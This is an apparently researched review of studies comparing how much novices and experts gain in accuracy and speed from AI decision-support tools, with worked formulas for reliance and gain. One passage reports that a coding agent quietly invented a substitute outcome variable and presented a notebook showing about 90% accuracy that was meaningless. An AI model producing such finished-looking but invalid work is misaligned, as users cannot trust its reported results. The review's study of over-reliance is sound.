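# Novices and experts using AI decision-support tools: who gains more in speed, accuracy and justification, and why

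## What do "novice", "expert" and "gain" mean in this research?

AI decision-support tools give a person a prediction, recommendation, draft or analysis and leave the final decision to that person. Radiologists use them to read scans, consultants use them to write drafts, and programmers and data analysts hand them large parts of their work. A user can gain in speed, in accuracy, or in the quality of the reasons behind a decision. Trials disagree on whether experts or novices gain more, partly because researchers mean different things by "expert" and calculate "gain" in different ways, which can reverse the result.

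Suppose a junior doctor and a senior radiologist look at the same chest X-ray, and a tool displays a 72% probability of pneumonia. The senior radiologist already suspected pneumonia and moves on, so the suggestion helped very little. It helped the junior doctor much more, because he had noticed nothing and now looks again. But if the number is wrong, he has less knowledge with which to reject it.

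This suggests that the less experienced doctor usually gains more, but the more experienced of two radiologists gained more in *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, a study of lung cancer imaging. Both used the same model. The radiologist with 26 years of experience improved significantly in accuracy and in sensitivity (the share of true cases a reader catches). The one with 15 years did not, but had performed better without the model. Two readers are too few to generalize from, but it is unclear whether "expert" should mean the one with more years of experience or the one with the higher unaided score.

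### What the tool leaves to the user

The simplest tools output a label or a probability. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) gave 140 radiologists a model's predicted probabilities for 15 chest X-ray findings, with no explanation and no marked region on the image. The radiologists still had to read the image, decide whether each probability fitted it, and make the final judgment.

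A chatbot takes over more of the task. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentine adults to answer a boss's email about a failing business, and gave a randomly chosen group of them a chat assistant that already had the relevant report. The assistant could diagnose the problem and write the reply, but the user still had to ask for something useful and choose what to use from its answers.

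An agent carries out many steps by itself. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 professionals at a large technology company who used a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The agent planned, wrote code and ran it, which left the user to frame the problem, decide what to hand over and check the result. This is a small amount of work, but it is hard to do well. The dataset didn't record who had actually left, and by default the agent invented a substitute for that record from the same variables it then used as predictors. The finished-looking notebook showed about 90% accuracy for the resulting model, but that figure had no real meaning.

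### Four things that researchers call expertise

*Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025), a scoping review of clinical studies, found that researchers typically separate experts from non-experts by years in the job or formal rank. These measures are common because they are easy to look up. The practice predates AI tools. According to *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, six of eight radiology studies in a large meta-analysis of eye-tracking research defined expertise solely by training level or years. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, a systematic review, grouped readers by under five, five to nine, and ten or more years of experience. Many of its studies had only one reader in a group, so a finding about "experienced readers" may describe a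 single person.

Both measures capture reputation at least as well as they capture skill. In *Expert Status and Performance*, participants in a series of workshops rated how well they expected one another to perform. These expectations, formed from the usual signs of status, correlated at about 0.5 with years of experience in the first three workshops. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* states that establishing expertise, as opposed to experience, requires a criterion based on performance. The study still classified its doctors by job title, which suggests that a performance criterion is hard to apply.

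Unaided skill is a better criterion, and researchers measure it by having each person do the task without the tool and scoring the result. Yu and colleagues recorded radiologists' years of experience, chest subspecialty and unaided error separately, so that they could test whether each predicts who gains. Few studies are large enough to make these comparisons.

Knowledge of the specific task is narrower still. Skill in medicine transfers poorly from one problem to the next. *Clinical Reasoning* calls this the most reproducible result in its field and reports that success on a problem in one discipline predicts little about success in another. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* traces the finding to studies from the 1970s, in which a doctor's performance on one case did not predict performance on the next. An expert cardiologist may therefore be close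 to a novice at diagnosing a skin lesion.

Rank and task knowledge can differ widely, as they did among the 20 professionals in the agent study. Ma and colleagues scored each person's data-science expertise from 28 survey items and split the group at the widest gap in the scores. Five of the 11 senior employees counted as novices, including a software engineer with more than ten years in the role. A senior designer had the lowest score. Two of the nine juniors, both data scientists, counted as experts. The scores are self-ratings, so they are an imperfect guide to skill, but a split by rank would have classified seven of the 20 people differently.

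For this question, "novice" and "expert" are best defined relative to the task. A novice is a user with little knowledge of the task, regardless of seniority or skill elsewhere, and an expert is a user with substantial training or practice in it. Few studies apply exactly this criterion, and some use a different one altogether. Cruces and colleagues, for example, compared people with different levels of schooling on a task they designed to require no industry knowledge, so their groups differ in general skill and neither consists of experts in the task.

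### Speed, accuracy and reasons

Speed is the simplest of the three to measure. It is the time a person takes per case or task, with and without the tool. Accuracy is usually the percentage of decisions that are correct, which was the measure in 26 of the 33 studies of performance that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. This measure requires an agreed right answer. Where doctors give a probability instead of a yes or no, researchers can measure how far the estimate is from a reference value. In the measure Yu and colleagues used, a radiologist who estimates 40% when the reference value is 70% has an absolute error of 30 points.

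Scoring people's reasons requires a rubric, which lists what a good answer contains and gives points for each item. In the business task, graders gave up to six points for the diagnosis and up to four for the proposed solution, but a solution that missed the root cause earned zero. A separate ten-point scale covered spelling, clarity, organisation and tone. This separation matters because a chatbot can improve the prose without improving the argument. However, giving zero for a missed root cause ties the score for reasons to whether the conclusion is correct. To measure justification separately from accuracy, a rubric must allow a well-argued wrong answer to score higher than a right answer reached by luck. Rubrics for clinical reasoning have the same problem.

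Understanding is a separate outcome, meaning what the user can explain afterwards without the tool. Ma and colleagues graded each notebook for completeness and validity, then asked the user who made it what had replaced the missing data and which variables the model used. A document produced with an agent can contain a sound justification that its nominal author could not repeat.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

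Accuracy with a tool depends on when the user follows its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. In an invented example of how both affect a gain, a novice judges 100 yes-or-no cases and would get 60 right without the tool.

- Of the 40 cases she would have got wrong, the tool is right in 28. She takes its advice in 20 of these and rejects it in eight, which is under-reliance.
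- Of the 60 cases she would have got right, the tool is wrong in ten. She follows it in four, which is over-reliance.

She ends with 60 + 20 − 4 = 76 correct. The net gain of 16 does not show the eight corrections she missed or the four new mistakes she made. If she had accepted every suggestion without thinking, she would have scored 78, so high accuracy with a good tool is not evidence of good judgment about when to use it.

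The tool is also wrong in the remaining 12 of her 40 errors. The plain definition counts these as over-reliance, although the tool changed nothing. Some researchers therefore count only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice, which requires collecting that answer before showing the advice. Other common measures leave out correctness, so a person can score high on them by following bad advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists two of these: the "switch fraction", which is how often people change their answer to match the advice, and the "weight of advice", which is how far they move towards it.

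Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers. The most careful measurements of reliance therefore mostly describe novices, which leaves a gap in the evidence on experts.

### Points gained and errors removed

Now give the same tool to an expert who gets 90% right alone and 95% with help. The novice has an absolute gain of 16 percentage points and the expert one of five. But the novice removed 16 of 40 errors, or 40%, while the expert removed five of ten, or 50%. The formula for the share of errors removed is

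share of errors removed = (aided % correct − unaided % correct) / (100 − unaided % correct).

The expert gained more on this measure. A statistician might prefer to compare odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The odds rise by a factor of 2.1 for both people, so neither gains more on that measure. Bounded scales are known to produce such discrepancies, and *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* explains that a difference between two effects can exist on one scale and disappear on another.

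The business experiment supplies real figures, for the percentage of people who identified the root cause of the problem.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Absolute gain | Share of errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice (invented) | 60% | 76% | 16 points | 40% | 2.1 |
| Expert (invented) | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 50% | 2.1 |
| Less schooling (trial) | 49.5% | 84.1% | 34.6 points | 69% | 5.4 |
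| More schooling (trial) | 64.7% | 88.1% | 23.4 points | 66% | 4.0 |

Cruces and colleagues report that the 11-point difference in absolute gain is statistically significant. But the two groups removed nearly the same share of their errors, so most of the less educated group's apparent advantage on this outcome came from having more errors to remove.

That is a ceiling effect. Nobody can score above 100%, so an expert who starts at 90% can gain at most ten points, not the novice's 16, even with a flawless tool. The radiologist with 15 years of experience may have reached such a limit, according to that study. Test design can also create a ceiling, since easy cases leave a strong reader no room to improve. Cruces and colleagues piloted their task until it was hard for the less educated group but still feasible without AI, to avoid both a ceiling and the opposite problem, a floor.

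Dividing a gain by the room for improvement can still bias a comparison between novices and experts. Physics teachers have used this formula for decades under the name "normalized gain", following Richard Hake, who adopted it because classes with high starting scores had less room to improve. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, checked it on 4,551 students in 89 courses and concluded that it favours groups that start high. The formula is also sensitive to single cases when someone makes few errors. An expert who goes from two errors in 20 cases to one has halved her errors by getting one more case right.

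The measure of gain should depend on the question. A hospital deciding whom to equip cares about additional correct diagnoses, which are measured in percentage points of accuracy. Someone asking whether knowledge helps people use a tool learns more from the share of errors removed, provided the experts made enough errors for that share to be meaningful. The choice of measure also matters for speed. *To transform or not to transform* gives a word-recognition example in which a helpful cue cuts younger adults' response time from 700 to 600 milliseconds and older adults' from 910 to 780. The older group saves more time, but both groups' response times fall by the same 14%.

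### Regression to the mean

Another error can make weak performers seem to gain from a tool that does nothing. Two equally good doctors, who would each get 75% right in the long run, could easily score 65% and 85% on a test of 20 cases by luck. If a researcher labels them "weak" and "strong" and retests them with a useless tool, the best forecast for both is still 75%, so the "weak" doctor would appear to gain ten points and the "strong" one to lose ten.

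The problem arises because researchers use the same noisy score to sort people into groups and as the baseline for computing their gain. Yu and colleagues show that this can make weaker radiologists appear to benefit most from AI. When they used all available cases to measure both unaided error and improvement from AI, each additional point of unaided error went with about 0.36 points more improvement, a highly significant result. The relation was no longer statistically significant when they measured unaided error on one set of patient cases and improvement on another, a method called split sampling.

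The same caution applies wherever a gap between weak and strong performers seems to close. In *Floor Raiser or Ceiling Limiter?*, Fan, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared stories that 38 children made with and without an AI storytelling system. The quality gap between weaker and stronger storytellers was 83.5% narrower with AI. Expert raters judged each child's baseline skill against what is expected at that grade. If they used the same unaided stories that were compared with the AI-assisted ones, the gap would probably have narrowed somewhat even if the tool were useless.

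Sorting people by years of experience, rank or schooling avoids the problem, because luck on the test doesn't affect which group they go into. But years and rank measure skill less well than test scores do. A researcher without enough cases to split must therefore choose between a weak measure of expertise and a good one that exaggerates the gains of people who scored low by chance.

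## Who gains more in accuracy?

AI improves the accuracy of expert and less expert doctors by similar amounts in about half of the studies that compare them, and less expert doctors gain more in most of the rest. Of the 17 such studies in a review by Jackson and colleagues, nine found similar gains, six found larger gains for non-experts, and two found larger gains for experts.

A count like this treats every study equally, however large or carefully done it was. A six-to-two split is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if chance alone decided which group gained more, eight studies would split at least that unevenly, in either direction, about 29% of the time.

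The nine studies with similar gains are also hard to interpret. Five of them had 54 or fewer participants. Detecting a difference between two groups' gains takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of the same size, so a small study can easily miss a real difference. "Similar" can also mean that neither group gained. In one of the nine, a trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a chatbot did not improve the diagnoses of 50 physicians.

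The review also included only health professionals with relevant clinical knowledge, so the non-experts were people such as trainees and generalists. It left out studies with fewer than 30 participants, which ruled out 222 papers at the last stage of selection. Many reader studies, in which clinicians judge the same kind of images with and without AI, have only five or ten readers, so the review doesn't cover them.

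### Small reader studies

In these smaller studies, junior doctors often gain much more than senior ones. In *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning*, Huo, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians to judge 82 hip X-rays of children under eight. The physicians first worked alone, then four weeks later judged the same X-rays with a model that drew a box around each suspected fracture and showed a confidence score.

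The main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve plots the share of fractures a reader catches against the share of healthy hips the reader wrongly flags, as the threshold for calling a fracture moves from strict to lenient. The area is the probability that the reader finds a randomly chosen fractured hip more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

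The three less experienced readers, a junior radiologist and two emergency physicians, averaged 0.735 without the tool and 0.818 with it. The two senior radiologists started at 0.862 and 0.874 and gained about 0.01 each, which could easily be chance. Of the 26 X-rays that showed a fracture, the junior radiologist found 19 without the tool and 22 with it. One emergency physician went from 18 to 20 and the other from 17 to 21. The seniors found 22 and 23, with or without the tool. The model alone found 21.

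The less experienced readers also gained more relative to their room for improvement. They closed 31% of the gap between their unaided score and a perfect score, while the seniors closed only 9%, so a ceiling effect does not fully explain this result. Everyone worked without the tool first, so practice may account for some of the improvement, but the seniors had the same practice and barely changed.

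A bigger problem is that three readers are too few to represent junior doctors in general. The significance tests mainly measure how much the result would vary with other X-rays rather than with other doctors.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented differential diagnosis of granulomatous rosacea and lupus miliaris disseminatus faciei*, tested ten clinicians on two rare facial skin diseases that look alike. Each clinician chose between the two diagnoses for 30 patients, then did so again five months later with a model's prediction. The general practitioners' accuracy improved the most.

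| Study | Users | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 2 general practitioners | 58.3% | 68.3% | 10.0 points | 24% |
| | 5 dermatology residents | 64.7% | 69.3% | 4.6 points | 13% |
| | 3 dermatologists | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 points | 11% |
| Huo and colleagues | 3 less experienced readers | 0.735 | 0.818 | 0.083 | 31% (of distance to 1) |
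| | 2 senior radiologists | 0.868 | 0.880 | 0.012 | 9% (of distance to 1) |

With 30 patients, the general practitioners' ten-point gain means each got three more patients right on average, compared with one more for each dermatologist. A few lucky guesses could change the order of the groups.

Junior pathologists also gained more than senior ones from a newer tool. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without a model. Using the model raised their overall accuracy from 83.2% to 91.7%. All eight improved, the juniors by 12.5 percentage points and the seniors by 4.4.

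Reviews that combine such studies are limited by the same small numbers. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* describes a study of 18 readers in which those with under five years of experience became about as sensitive to lung nodules as those with ten or more. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a meta-analysis on lung nodules in CT scans, reports that sensitivity improved by 17.4 points for juniors and 11 for seniors. But the figure for seniors comes from a single study, by Hsu and colleagues, and the definition of "junior" varied between studies, so the meta-analysis warns against concluding that juniors benefit more. The cancer review also uses the Hsu study as one of its main examples, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

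*AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviewed work from 2021 to early 2026. Trainees, emergency physicians and other non-specialists generally had the largest absolute gains in accuracy, which narrowed the gap to experts but did not close it. Experts gained less in accuracy, though some detected more subtle injuries or agreed with one another more often.

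AI also helped more consistently with hips and limbs than with other parts of the body. It sometimes produced extra false alarms for wrists and ribs, and the models missed more spinal fractures than attending radiologists did. So a junior doctor's large gain on hip X-rays may not carry over to neck X-rays. Glinkowski and colleagues did not pool the results or formally score the quality of each study, so their review is better evidence for the direction of the pattern than for its size.

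### A language model and rare blood diseases

The tools in these imaging studies mark or classify a picture. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), a team at a hospital in Chengdu, tested whether a language model has a similar effect when doctors must produce a diagnosis themselves. For *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, they recruited 28 physicians, seven at each of four levels: post-residency physicians, attending physicians from other specialties, attending haematologists and consultant haematologists.

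Each physician diagnosed five patients from their admission records. For each patient, the physician gave a diagnosis alone, answered again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1, and answered a third time after reading the model's reasoning. The researchers scored each answer from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (completely correct).

Before seeing the model's list, both groups of non-haematologists scored significantly lower than both groups of haematologists. Afterwards, the four groups' scores did not differ significantly. Only the two groups of non-haematologists had improved significantly, probably because the haematologists had scored high from the start.

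This is good evidence that the non-specialists gained. Because job titles defined the groups, regression to the mean can't explain their improvement. It is weaker evidence that the gap closed. With seven physicians at each level, a sizeable gap could remain without reaching significance. A significant improvement in one group but not in another also doesn't prove that the gains differ, since the two results may fall just on either side of the significance threshold. A direct test would compare the sizes of the gains.

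The benefit also depended on the list containing the right disease. When the disease was missing, the physicians' answers almost always stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio for this effect was about 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to almost 5,900, which makes the direction clear but leaves the size essentially unknown. In an earlier phase of the study, the best of seven models included the right disease in its ten suggestions for 70% of 158 patient records. A non-specialist could therefore expect little or no help with the other 30%.

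### The study of 140 radiologists

A 2024 study of radiologists by Yu and colleagues had far more readers and did not find this pattern. With AI, a radiologist's average absolute error changed by anywhere from 1.4 points better to 1.3 points worse. These differences are meaningful, given that average errors without AI ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

The researchers then tested whether a hospital could predict who would benefit. As a benchmark, they split 136 radiologists into halves by how much each had actually gained, and the halves differed by 0.83 points. When they instead split the group by gains predicted from years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, the halves differed by only 0.02 points, and the half with the lower predicted gain did slightly better.

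Unaided skill did not reliably predict the gain either, as the split-sample analysis showed. When the researchers tested each of the 15 X-ray findings separately, unaided skill was significantly related to the gain for three of them, and for none after correcting for the 15 tests. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered more than the radiologist's background. When the prediction was within 20 points of the reference value, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by about 17. AI errors this large were rare, occurring in only 371 readings.

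This study is the best evidence against a general rule that weaker users gain more, but it could have missed a modest difference, because the average gain in each predicted half is uncertain by about 0.3 points in either direction. The participants were also all radiologists, with a median of six years of experience, so their range of expertise was narrower than in the hip study, where emergency physicians gained and senior radiologists did not.

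The tool's AI predictions also did not improve performance on average, according to *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), which reports on the experiment that supplied the data. The experiment is therefore a poor test of who gains most from a good tool.

The closest thing to a reply is a reanalysis of the same experiment, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026). Martin used all 227 available radiologists and counted each judgment as right or wrong, whereas the earlier study measured the size of the error. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with AI, which removes about 5% of errors. To limit regression to the mean, Martin measured each radiologist's skill on all patients except the one whose result was being analyzed.

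Radiologists who were less accurate without AI tended to gain more accuracy with it, but this relation narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Martin then controlled for calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their share of correct answers. Among radiologists with similar calibration, the relation was twice as strong and clearly significant. Being one standard deviation (the typical spread among the radiologists) less accurate was associated with about 0.7 percentage points more improvement.

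This is because two tendencies partly cancel out. Less accurate radiologists have more errors to correct, but in this dataset they also tend to be worse calibrated, and those with poor calibration gained less. An analysis of accuracy alone doesn't separate these tendencies.

This makes it more plausible that weaker radiologists gain more, but it is not an independent replication because it uses the same data. In a subsample of 140 radiologists that may match the one in the 2024 study, neither accuracy nor calibration was significantly related to the gain. The effect is also small in practice. A hospital that gave the tool only to its less accurate radiologists would get perhaps one more correct judgment per hundred than if it gave the tool only to its more accurate ones.

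A broader comparison suggests that strong performers can gain too. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed five datasets in which the same people judged the same cases with and without AI advice. Two datasets concerned skin cancer, and the others concerned colonoscopy, fake videos and whether a defendant would be rearrested. The study split people into thirds by unaided accuracy, and all three groups did better with advice.

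Regression to the mean may exaggerate the gain of the lowest third in this analysis. But it would shrink the measured gain of the highest third, so that gain is probably real. As among the radiologists, people who did better without AI also did better with it.

### People with no medical training

The best test so far found no gain in accuracy among complete novices, who should gain the most if less expertise meant a larger gain. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial at Oxford with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They then chose one of five responses, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

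Three groups each used a chatbot built on a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, a significant difference.

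Much of the models' knowledge was lost in two steps, starting when people described the problem. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information, though in seven of those 16 the user added symptoms later. Across all conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time, far less often than when they were given the full text.

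The second loss came when people chose among the suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. The users' final answers were correct for 39% of the conditions they listed, which is barely better than if the users had chosen from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) emphasizes the first of these problems. Before medical knowledge can help, someone must turn a patient's complaints into a usable description of the case, which doctors normally do by taking a history. In a classic study the paper cites, doctors could reach the diagnosis they finally accepted from the referral letter and history alone for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

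The business experiment by Cruces and colleagues fits this explanation. Its participants gained a great deal without being experts, but their chatbot already had the relevant report, so it mattered less if they left something out.

A little medical training may also make a large difference. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% in the control group. In one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the model got the diagnosis right, and none of the control group did. The students were typically in their eighth semester, so they had medical training but were novices in rheumatology. The two trials used different cases and scoring, so the contrast with the public is only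 suggestive.

The control group in the Oxford trial could search the internet, so the trial does not rule out that chatbots improve on lay people's unaided judgment. The trial also used models from 2024, and stronger ones may ask better questions or give clearer advice.

Still, a better model does not guarantee safe advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also describes an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the tool recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. That evaluation tested only the tool's own recommendations, so it does not show how much newer models help the people who use them.

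### How far the pattern extends

Junior doctors, medical students and doctors working outside their specialty gained the most in these studies. Specialists often gained little, and the public gained nothing over a web search. The evidence that gains rise over the first years of training and then fall comes only from comparing very different experiments, because no study here tested lay people, trainees and specialists on the same task with the same tool.

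Another weakness is that researchers often choose cases so that disease is common, which saves time but changes the task. In the hip study, about a third of the X-rays showed a fracture, and when less experienced readers using AI reported a fracture, they were right about 69% of the time. If only one X-ray in 100 showed a fracture, and these readers caught fractures and raised false alarms at the same rates, they would be right only about 5% of the time when they reported one. A gain in accuracy on a test set can therefore look quite different in a clinic, where most of the work may be ruling out false alarms.

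Most of the tools are also old for this field. The review by Jackson and colleagues covers papers up to May 2025, mostly about image classifiers that offer little interaction. The Oxford trial and the blood disease study used language models from 2024. The lung pathology model is more recent, and juniors still gained more from it. However, better tools need not favour novices. A model that is only as good as a senior radiologist is of little help to that radiologist, but a clearly better one could correct errors made by both juniors and seniors.

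## Why does the same tool add more accuracy for one user than for another?

As in the example of the novice who judged 100 yes-or-no cases, a user's gain in accuracy is the share of decisions she changes from wrong to right by following the tool, minus the share she changes from right to wrong, and her knowledge affects both shares.

### A formula for the gain

Four quantities determine the gain:

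- h is the user's unaided accuracy.
- t is the tool's accuracy.
- a is the chance that a user who is wrong accepts the tool's answer when it is right.
- b is the chance that a user who is right accepts the tool's answer when it is wrong.

Suppose that the user's errors and the tool's errors are independent, so that the cases one gets wrong are no harder than usual for the other. Then

gain = (1 − h) · t · a − h · (1 − t) · b.

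The first term is the share of decisions the user corrects by accepting the tool's answer when she is wrong and the tool is right. The second term is the share she spoils by following the tool when she is right and it is wrong. Under-reliance lowers a, and over-reliance raises b.

In an invented example, a tool is right 85% of the time. A novice is right 60% of the time on her own, accepts 80% of the tool's useful corrections and gives up half of the right answers it contradicts. An expert is right 85% of the time on her own, accepts 40% of the useful corrections and gives up 10% of the right answers the tool contradicts.

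Novice: 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.60 × 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.272 − 0.045 = 0.227

Expert: 0.15 × 0.85 × 0.4 − 0.85 × 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.051 − 0.013 = 0.038

The novice's accuracy rises by about 23 percentage points and the expert's by about four. The novice also removes a larger share of her errors, more than half compared with about a quarter for the expert.

The expert would still gain 3.8 points if she accepted advice as readily as the novice does, because she would make twice as many corrections but five times as many new mistakes. Stubbornness therefore does not explain her small gain. She would do better only if she accepted more of the right advice without accepting more of the wrong advice. If a rose to 0.8 and b stayed at 0.1, her gain would be 8.9 points.

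The novice needs much less judgment than the expert to do well with the tool. If she accepted all its answers, she would match its 85% accuracy and gain 25 points, barely more than she gains now. The expert would gain nothing by doing the same, because the tool is no more accurate than she is.

### Cases that the tool gets wrong

A tool that is right 85% of the time overall can be much worse on some kinds of cases. Suppose it is right on only 30% of a group of hard cases, and the two users' own accuracy and habits stay the same.

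| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right 85% of the time: corrected | 27.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Tool right 85% of the time: spoiled | 4.5 points | 1.3 points |
| **Gain** | **22.7 points** | **3.8 points** |
| Tool right 30% of the time: corrected | 9.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Tool right 30% of the time: spoiled | 21.0 points | 6.0 points |
| **Gain** | **−11.4 points** | **−4.2 points** |

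The novice now loses about 11 points and the expert about four. Because the novice follows the tool more readily, she gains more when it is good and loses more when it is bad.

However, as the tool becomes less accurate, it stops helping the expert before it stops helping the novice. The expert gains only if the tool is right more than about 59% of the time, while the novice gains if it is right more than about 48% of the time. The expert gets many more answers right on her own, so even though she rarely gives up a right answer for the tool's wrong one, these losses soon outnumber the few errors it helps her correct.

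How much accuracy the novice loses depends on the assumption that she gets 60% of the hard cases right without the tool. If these cases are hard for her too and she gets only 40% right, her corrections and new mistakes almost cancel out. The tool reduces accuracy most on cases that are easy for people but hard for the tool.

### When the user and the tool make the same mistakes

The user's errors and the tool's are unlikely to be fully independent when both work from the same material, such as a radiologist and a model reading the same X-ray. If they tend to fail on the same cases, they disagree less often, so there are fewer cases where the tool's advice could correct the user's answer or make it wrong.

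Let c be the extra share of cases that both get wrong, beyond the (1 − h)(1 − t) expected if their errors were independent. Both kinds of disagreement then shrink by c:

gain = [(1 − h) · t − c] · a − [h · (1 − t) − c] · b.

This equals the earlier gain minus c · (a − b), so shared errors reduce the gain of anyone who accepts right advice more readily than wrong advice.

In the extreme case, the expert fails on exactly the same 15% of cases as the tool, so the two never disagree and she gains nothing. The novice would gain 20 points even if she failed on every case that the tool gets wrong, because she also makes many mistakes that the tool does not. If the user and the tool fail on different cases, c is negative and the gain rises. An expert can therefore gain more from a tool whose weaknesses differ from hers than from an equally accurate tool that shares them.

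The formula simplifies by treating a and b as fixed. People are probably less sure of themselves on hard cases, so they may give up a right answer more easily when the tool is also likely to be wrong. An experiment with tutors suggests that this happens.

### Tutors and non-tutors with the same tool

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for finding online study participants. After a training module on effective praise, all participants judged whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. Effective praise links a specific accomplishment to the student's effort, so "good job" does not qualify. Two experienced tutors and a learning scientist had determined the correct answers.

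Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. In one condition, they had no AI. In the other four, they saw a GPT-4 verdict, either alone or with a written reason, highlighting of the relevant words, or both. The researchers chose the cases so that the tool was right 80% of the time in every condition. They also made its first five verdicts correct so that participants would not lose confidence in it early.

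In the table, the first figure in each cell is for tutors and the second for non-tutors.

| Condition | Correct overall | Wrong when the tool was wrong | Wrong when the tool was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 69.6% / 71.4% | 51.6% / 53.6% | 25.1% / 22.3% |
| Verdict only | 70.3% / 74.2% | 66.0% / 75.5% | 20.6% / 13.4% |
| Verdict and written reason | 72.6% / 74.8% | 75.0% / 79.7% | 15.6% / 11.5% |
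| Verdict and highlighting | 70.7% / 76.2% | 65.4% / 79.2% | 20.2% / 9.9% |
| Verdict and both | 72.9% / 76.8% | 71.8% / 83.9% | 16.0% / 8.3% |

With AI, the non-tutors' accuracy rose by between 2.8 and 5.4 points, depending on the condition, and the tutors' by between 0.7 and 3.3. The non-tutors followed the tool more, so they made fewer mistakes when it was right and more when it was wrong. Since it was right four times out of five, following it prevented more mistakes than it caused. The tutors overrode more of its correct verdicts. Neither group reached the 80% it would have scored by accepting every verdict.

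There is fairly strong evidence that non-tutors followed the tool more, but only weak evidence that they gained more, because the difference between the two groups' gains was not statistically significant (p = 0.34).

The tutors were experts by training, but without AI they were also no more accurate than the non-tutors on this task. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether high skill reduces the gain, but it is useful for studying acceptance because h was almost the same in both groups. The tutors rejected advice as experts might, but without the extra accuracy that would justify it. Age could also have played a part, since the tutors were 22 on average and the others 39.

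People working without AI were more often wrong on the cases that the tool also got wrong. Tutors erred on 52% of those cases and on 25% of the cases the tool got right. The figures for non-tutors were similar.

Comparing that condition with the verdict-only condition gives rough values for a and b. When the tool was right, the tutors corrected about 18% of their errors and the non-tutors about 40%. When it was wrong, the tutors gave up about 30% of their right answers and the non-tutors about 47%. These are net changes, because participants did not record an answer before seeing the verdict. Both groups were more easily swayed by wrong advice than by right advice, and they gained accuracy only because right advice was four times as common. Wrong advice probably swayed them more because the tool's errors fell on difficult cases, where even people with the right answer were unsure of it.

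Participants followed the tool more when it gave a written reason, whether its verdict was right or wrong, so under-reliance fell and over-reliance rose. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy. A judgment took six to seven seconds with the verdict alone and ten to thirteen with an explanation.

### Who follows wrong advice

Experience gives some protection against a tool's mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, in which 27 radiologists gave each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for how suspicious the image is. They believed that a newly developed AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

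*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly.

| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
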